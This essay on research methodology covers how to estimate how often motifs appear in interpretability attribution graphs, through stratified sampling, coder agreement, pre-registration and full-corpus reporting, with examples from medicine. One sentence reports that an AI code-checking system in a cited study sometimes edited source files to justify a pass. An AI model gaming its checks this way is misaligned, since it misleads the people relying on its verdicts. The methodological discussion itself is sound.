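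The study therefore supports the claim that a set of features recurs within each dataset, at least when the graph explains a probe. Some of these features may recur because the prompts share a subject or wording, as in the name task. Tracing the same concepts in a second, differently written dataset would show which features still recur.

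## Sampling, pre-registration and reporting that would support a frequency

To estimate how common a motif is, a research team has to choose prompts without regard to their graphs and then account for every prompt it chose. The design below is mostly ordinary survey practice applied to attribution graphs. The running example is the two-step motif, in which a model uses an intermediate concept that neither the prompt nor the answer mentions, such as Texas when the prompt mentions Dallas and the answer is Austin. The team and results in this example are invented.

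### Choosing the population

The team first has to decide which prompts its figure will describe.

| Population | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | Public, so other researchers can draw the same sample | Little of it resembles a conversation with an assistant |
| User chats | Close to what a deployed model does | Mostly private, and specific to one product and period |
| A benchmark | Has known answers, so the team can study errors separately | Its makers chose the questions, often for their difficulty |

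The right population to sample from depends on the claim. A claim about how an assistant answers its users needs a sample of chats, while web text suits a claim about how a model predicts ordinary writing. The team in this example chooses all messages sent to one assistant in a given month.

Outsiders could not inspect those messages, but a company could let an independent body check its sample of chats. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, recommends that developers show any details they cannot publish to such a body, which then provides a statement for the report.

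After defining the population, the team still has to decide how to handle duplicate messages and heavy users. If ten thousand people sent the same question, removing the duplicates would change the population from messages to distinct messages. The team wants to describe actual use, so it keeps the duplicates in the sampling frame, but it draws at most one message per user so that a few heavy users cannot dominate the sample.

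A frequency estimate also needs a rule for choosing which token to trace. Suppose the motif contributes to 5% of the tokens in a typical answer. Tracing one random token would find it in 5% of answers, but tracing 20 and counting the answer if any of them showed the motif would find it in about 64%, if the tokens were independent. In this example, a team would trace one random token per answer and state this rule next to its result.

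### Drawing a stratified sample

A simple random sample might contain very few messages about programming. The team therefore divides the messages into strata and draws 200 at random from each, so it knows every message's chance of selection. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table is calculated as if all 600 graphs were readable.

| Stratum | Share of all messages | Prompts sampled | Share with the motif |
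|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions | 70% | 200 | 40% |
| Long conversations | 20% | 200 | 10% |
| Programming | 10% | 200 | 5% |

Pooling all 600 graphs would give a frequency of 18% (110 graphs with the motif). That is too low, because short questions, which have the motif most often, make up 70% of the population but only a third of the sample. Weighting each stratum by its true share gives 0.7 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% + 0.1 × 5% = 30.5%, with a margin of error of about 4.8 percentage points. A hand-picked catalogue can't be corrected this way, because nobody knows how likely each prompt was to be included.

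### Fixing the tools and the criteria

Before drawing the sample, the team fixes everything that could change a graph. This includes the exact version of the model, the transcoder (the "dictionary" of features), the pruning threshold, the treatment of negative edges and whether the graph has attention nodes. It tries out its criteria on a few dozen pilot prompts, which it then leaves out of the study. For the two-step motif, the criteria might be:

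1. The graph has a supernode for a concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the traced token.
2. After pruning, a path still runs from the words of the prompt through this supernode to the output.
3. Suppressing the supernode lowers the probability of the traced token by at least a fifth, and by more than suppressing the same number of random active features does.

People judge the first two, and a program checks the third. The thresholds are arbitrary, but fixing them early stops the team from trying several and keeping the one that gives the most striking frequency. The team can also plan a second count at another pruning threshold, to see how much the result depends on that setting.

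### Two coders and some null graphs

Two coders independently mark the motif as present or absent in each graph, or mark the graph as unreadable. "Absent" means that the coder understands the graph well enough to rule the motif out. Without the "unreadable" option, coders would probably mark many confusing graphs as absent, and the estimated frequency would be too low.

The percentage of graphs on which the coders agree can be misleading when a motif is rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

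κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders each mark 10% of the graphs as having the motif, they will agree on 82% of the graphs by chance. Agreement on 90% then gives a kappa of only 0.44.

Good agreement is hard to achieve even on simpler material. For *Position* (2026), not the paper of that name discussed earlier, Lin and Liu had two people classify 30 interpretability papers. The coders shared a rubric and worked from titles, abstracts and basic publication details, yet kappa ranged from 0.26 to 0.56 across four questions. Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements on one question in two ways, counting 19 papers under a strict rule and 26 under a permissive one. Motif studies would do well to report both counts, as they did.

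The team also needs to know how often its coders are wrong. It mixes in null graphs, such as ones from a randomised copy of the model, and some graphs in which earlier interventions have confirmed the motif. The coders do not know which graphs are which. The estimate then becomes:

prevalence = (share marked present − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose the coders mark the motif as present in 30% of the sampled graphs, 5% of the null graphs and 80% of the confirmed ones. The estimated prevalence is (0.30 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 33%. If there were only 100 null graphs, the true false-positive rate could be from about 2% to 11%, and that uncertainty alone would give estimates from 36% down to 27%. Confirmed cases are probably also easier to recognise than average, so the real detection rate may be lower than 80% and the prevalence higher.

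### How many prompts are enough

For a simple random sample, the number of independent prompts needed for a given margin of error at 95% confidence is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / margin²

where p is the prevalence. The requirement is greatest when p is 50%. A margin of 5 percentage points then needs 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025, which rounds up to 385 prompts. If the prevalence is near 10%, 139 prompts are enough for the same margin, but a margin of 5 points is not much use for a motif that might occur on only 1% of prompts. Reducing the margin to 2 points takes 2,401 prompts in the worst case.

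This calculation assumes that the coders can read every graph. If they can read only a quarter, the team might trace 1,540 prompts to obtain 385 readable graphs. The next table shows what the team would gain if 60% of the readable graphs had the motif.

| | 385 prompts traced | 1,540 prompts traced |
|---|---|---|
| Readable graphs | 96 | 385 |
| Readable graphs with the motif | 58 | 231 |
| Share of readable graphs | 60% ± 10 points | 60% ± 5 points |
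| Possible prevalence, with no assumption about unreadable graphs | 15% to 90% | 15% to 90% |
| The same range with sampling error | 11% to 93% | 13% to 91% |

Tracing four times as many prompts halves the margin of error for readable graphs but barely narrows the range for the population. A tool that made half of the original 385 graphs readable would narrow that range far more. If the motif still appeared in 60% of the readable graphs, the range would be about 25% to 84%, including sampling error.

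The team should publish the range, the estimate and the counts behind them. With 385 prompts, it would report that 58 graphs had the motif, 38 did not and 289 were unreadable.

### Dividing the work between people and a model

At one to two hours per graph and $50 an hour, annotating 1,000 graphs by hand would cost $50,000 to $100,000, or twice that with two coders. Patel and colleagues' automated pipeline would do it for about $50 to $600. The pipeline is cheap enough to run on every graph, but its error rate for a given motif is unknown, so people still have to check some of its annotations.

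Suppose the pipeline flags 200 of 1,000 graphs as containing the motif. People then read 100 random graphs from those 200 and find the motif in 80. They also read 100 random graphs from the other 800 and find it in 10. The estimated frequency is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%, with a margin of about 5 points if all the graphs are readable. The pipeline's count alone would have given 20%.

The pipeline saves less work than one might hope. A simple random sample of 200 graphs, read by the same people without the pipeline, would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Most of the remaining uncertainty in the pipeline-assisted estimate comes from motifs the pipeline missed, so people should spend more of their time on graphs where it found none.

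### Auditing a filter

The same approach can show how much a filter has hidden. In Patel and colleagues' Wikipedia study, 990 of the 1,000 graphs were never reviewed by a human. Another team could check a random sample of 100 of those for planning.

If none of the 100 showed planning, the true share among the discarded graphs could still be roughly 3%. This follows from the rule of three, which puts the upper 95% limit at about 3/n when a random sample of n cases contains no instances. An exact calculation for this finite collection gives a limit of 27 graphs out of 990. That would rule out planning being common in the discarded graphs, but 27 is still a lot compared with the one published graph that appears to show planning. To rule out ten or more such graphs, the auditors would have to read 256 and find none.

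If they found planning in five of the 100, the best estimate would be about 50 graphs with planning in the discarded pile. With the published example, and assuming no others among the ten reviewed graphs, about 51 of the 1,000 graphs would show planning. One of those 51 was published, as was one of the other 949, which implies a selection ratio of about 19. This would be a very rough measurement, because only one graph of each kind was published.

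An audit of the discarded graphs cannot cover passages removed before tracing, so a full audit would also require tracing a random sample of those passages.

### What pre-registration can and cannot fix

The team pre-registers its sampling rule, criteria and analysis in a public archive. It also records how many prompts it will trace, how it will settle disagreements and how it will treat unreadable graphs. The team may still change the plan later, but readers can then see what changed.

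Tracing an open model takes so little time that a team could look at its graphs before registering. To prevent this, the team could register the sampling frame and the code, then select the prompts using a number that nobody controls, such as the result of a later lottery draw.

Pre-registration does not correct a poor sampling frame. If the team registered a plan to draw 385 graphs at random from those that users have made on Neuronpedia, it would get a good estimate of how common the motif is, but only among graphs that users chose to make. Pre-registration also does not improve the transcoder or make a vague criterion precise.

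A small self-published experiment from 2026 illustrates the benefit of pre-registration. The researchers had found that, within a graph from Gemma-2-2B, the names of two cities in the same country drew on very similar features, with a mean similarity of 0.921 (1 is a perfect match). But both names came from the same prompt, which could explain the similarity. Before comparing different graphs, the researchers recorded that they would abandon the finding if the mean fell below 0.1. It was 0.019, about the same as for cities in different countries (0.029), so they abandoned the finding.

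The recorded rule called for comparing cities in the same country, but the experiment compared the same city across different prompts. That should have been an easier test to pass, so the change does not save the finding. Readers can spot the change because the rule was recorded. An online forum automatically rejected the post describing the experiment, so the experiment is more useful as an example of the procedure than as evidence about the model.

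### Evidence from psychology and medicine

The strongest form of pre-registration in psychology is the registered report. Before anyone knows the results, reviewers assess the plan and the journal decides whether to publish the study. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

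Scheel and colleagues consider reduced publication bias, fewer false positives, or both to be a plausible part of the explanation. The comparison can't show how large a part, because researchers chose the format themselves, and those with doubtful hypotheses have more reason to want a promise of publication before starting.

Pre-registration without that promise has a weaker record. A later comparison of 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not pre-registered did not find a lower share of positive results in the pre-registered group, although those studies typically had larger samples. This suggests that a time-stamped plan may do little to reduce reporting bias in motif studies if journals and readers still reward only striking results.

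Medical researchers have measured selective reporting more directly. Companies seeking US approval for a drug must report their trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including ones that never appear in a journal. Erick Turner's group used these records in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008) to follow 74 trials of 12 drugs.

| FDA's assessment | Published in line with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA's view | Not published | Total |
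|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 3 | 11 | 22 | 36 |

Journals published 51 of the trials, and 48 of those (94%) appeared positive. According to the FDA, only 38 of all 74 trials (51%) were positive. The table shows two causes of this difference. Of the 51 published trials, 37 were positive by the FDA's standard, so the missing trials alone raised the share from 51% to 73%. Journals also presented 11 trials as positive that did not meet that standard, which raised the share to 94%. A catalogue can overstate a motif's frequency in the same two ways, if researchers leave out graphs without the motif or describe unclear graphs as instances of it.

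Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) updated the study with 30 trials of four newer drugs. Trial registration had become a requirement in 2005, and a 2007 law had made companies report results. Journals accurately reported 7 of the 15 negative trials of the newer drugs (47%), compared with 11% for the older drugs according to the update, or 8% based on the counts in the 2008 abstract (3 of 36). Reporting had improved a lot, but more than half of the newer drugs' negative trials were still missing or misrepresented.

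The new rules may not explain all of the improvement, since the newer trials were also about three times as large. Five trials of the drug vilazodone never appeared in a journal. All five were negative, and Turner and colleagues list no registry number for any of them, which fits the idea that registration helps.

### What full-corpus reporting adds

Turner's group could measure the bias only because the FDA had a record of every trial. Full-corpus reporting would provide a similar record for attribution graphs. The team would publish every sampled prompt with its graph, the coders' marks and the result of any intervention, even when the graph was unreadable or dull.

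Publishing every graph and pre-registering the criteria solve different problems. Suppose a team publishes all 385 of its graphs but did not pre-register its criteria. It might have tried 20 definitions of the motif and reported the one with the highest frequency. Readers could discover this by applying other definitions to the same graphs. If the team pre-registers its criteria but publishes only a percentage, readers know that it did not adjust the definition to suit the results. However, they cannot check the coding or recalculate the figure when a better tool becomes available.

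Full-corpus reporting is probably the more valuable of the two for estimating prevalence, provided the corpus is a proper sample. It also takes little extra work once the graphs exist. Readers have to trust that the corpus is complete, but pre-registering the list of prompts removes most of that worry because anyone can check whether a prompt is missing. A team could also release half of the graphs for developing criteria and keep the other half for a single test.

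### Proposals within interpretability

In *Rigor in AI*, Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) argue that AI researchers tend to equate rigour with using methods correctly, and they add reporting and interpretation as separate aspects of rigour. This distinction is useful for motif catalogues because a conclusion about frequency may be unjustified even if every intervention is sound.

The proposal that deals most directly with selection is *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026). To prevent cherry-picking, Lan and colleagues recommend testing on random or complete slices of the data and reporting negative cases. They also recommend trying several prompt templates, and they treat relying mainly on subjective human scoring as a warning sign. For results that don't fit into a paper, such as failed replications, they propose a public platform with continuous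 review. Unreadable graphs would also belong there, but the platform would need active users, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet recruited any.

Lin and Liu want any paper that makes a causal claim to say so in the abstract, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one of them and explain what would change if they failed. They report that none of their 30 papers had a section devoted to such assumptions. This evidence is limited because the coders did not read the full texts, though a separate audit searched the main text of ten papers and also found no such section. Both samples were hand-picked, so Lin and Liu rightly avoid treating the results as estimates for the whole field. Their rule would be easy to extend to frequencies. A team that reports a frequency of 60% would have to state its assumption that unreadable graphs resemble readable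 ones, and show how the figure would change if they do not.

Some problems can be found only by running the code. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI system that does this and tested it on 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 of them produced by AI agents. It found 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers had identified, and another 51 that they had missed. For example, a study of acronyms reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that its code used only the first 20 examples, while the full dataset gave 0.72.

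In that case the undisclosed subset made the result look slightly worse, so it was probably not deliberate cherry-picking. The same check would catch a motif count that left out part of the sample, but not prompts that researchers tried by hand and never included in their code. The checker also needs supervision, because Bai and colleagues report that in early runs it sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass.

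*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* shows how easily an audit can miss selection even when the auditor has the full stated procedure. In its example, a company explains its model's decisions by describing which changes to a person's details would have altered the outcome. The company claims to choose the explanation with the fewest changes, but secretly avoids any that involve sex, marital status or relationships. An auditor who checks the first 10 cases finds nothing wrong. In the first 100 cases, 8 explanations are worse than those the stated rule would have produced. At that rate, a random check of 10 cases would miss the problem 43% of the time.

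Auditors with more limited access can check even less, and those who see only the explanations can rarely verify anything. The paper recommends that explanation providers declare their random seeds in advance or average over several seeds. In a motif study, the most important seed is the one used to select the prompts.

A motif study could adopt several items from McCaslin and colleagues' standard: the number of test items, the agreement between human graders, a measure of uncertainty, the results that would count against the conclusion, and whether the developer registered those in advance. It would need to add the sampling frame, the number of prompts lost at each stage and the number of unreadable graphs.

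### Objections

Some researchers worry that formal standards would stifle creativity or come too early for such a young field. Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines should be minimal and open to revision, and that starting now would make disagreements explicit. The worry is reasonable for exploratory work, but only claims about frequency need the design above.

The tools are also changing quickly, so the graphs from any survey would soon be out of date. If the team keeps its list of sampled prompts, it can trace them again with each new tool and see how much the estimate changes.

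Standards can also become a formality. Lin and Liu concede that authors might fill the required section with stock phrases, and they want reviewers to look for real assumptions and tests. Stock phrases are somewhat harder to use when the standard requires numbers. Reporting that 289 of 385 graphs were unreadable is informative even if authors do it only because a journal requires it.

Web text, chats and benchmarks would all give different frequencies for a motif, and none of them is the true frequency for the model. This is a good reason to doubt any statement that a motif is common without saying where. A frequency for a named population of prompts is still meaningful, just as an unemployment rate is useful although it differs between countries. The differences can also be informative, for instance if a model uses a motif on 40% of benchmark questions but only 5% of real ones.

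Results from a stratified sample can also be adapted to other populations. In the three-stratum example, the motif's prevalence was 30.5% because most messages were short questions. For a product where 70% of messages are about programming, 20% belong to long conversations and 10% are short questions, the same results imply a prevalence of 0.7 × 5% + 0.2 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% = 9.5%. This works only if the messages within each stratum are similar for both products, which the second company could check by tracing a small random sample of its own messages.
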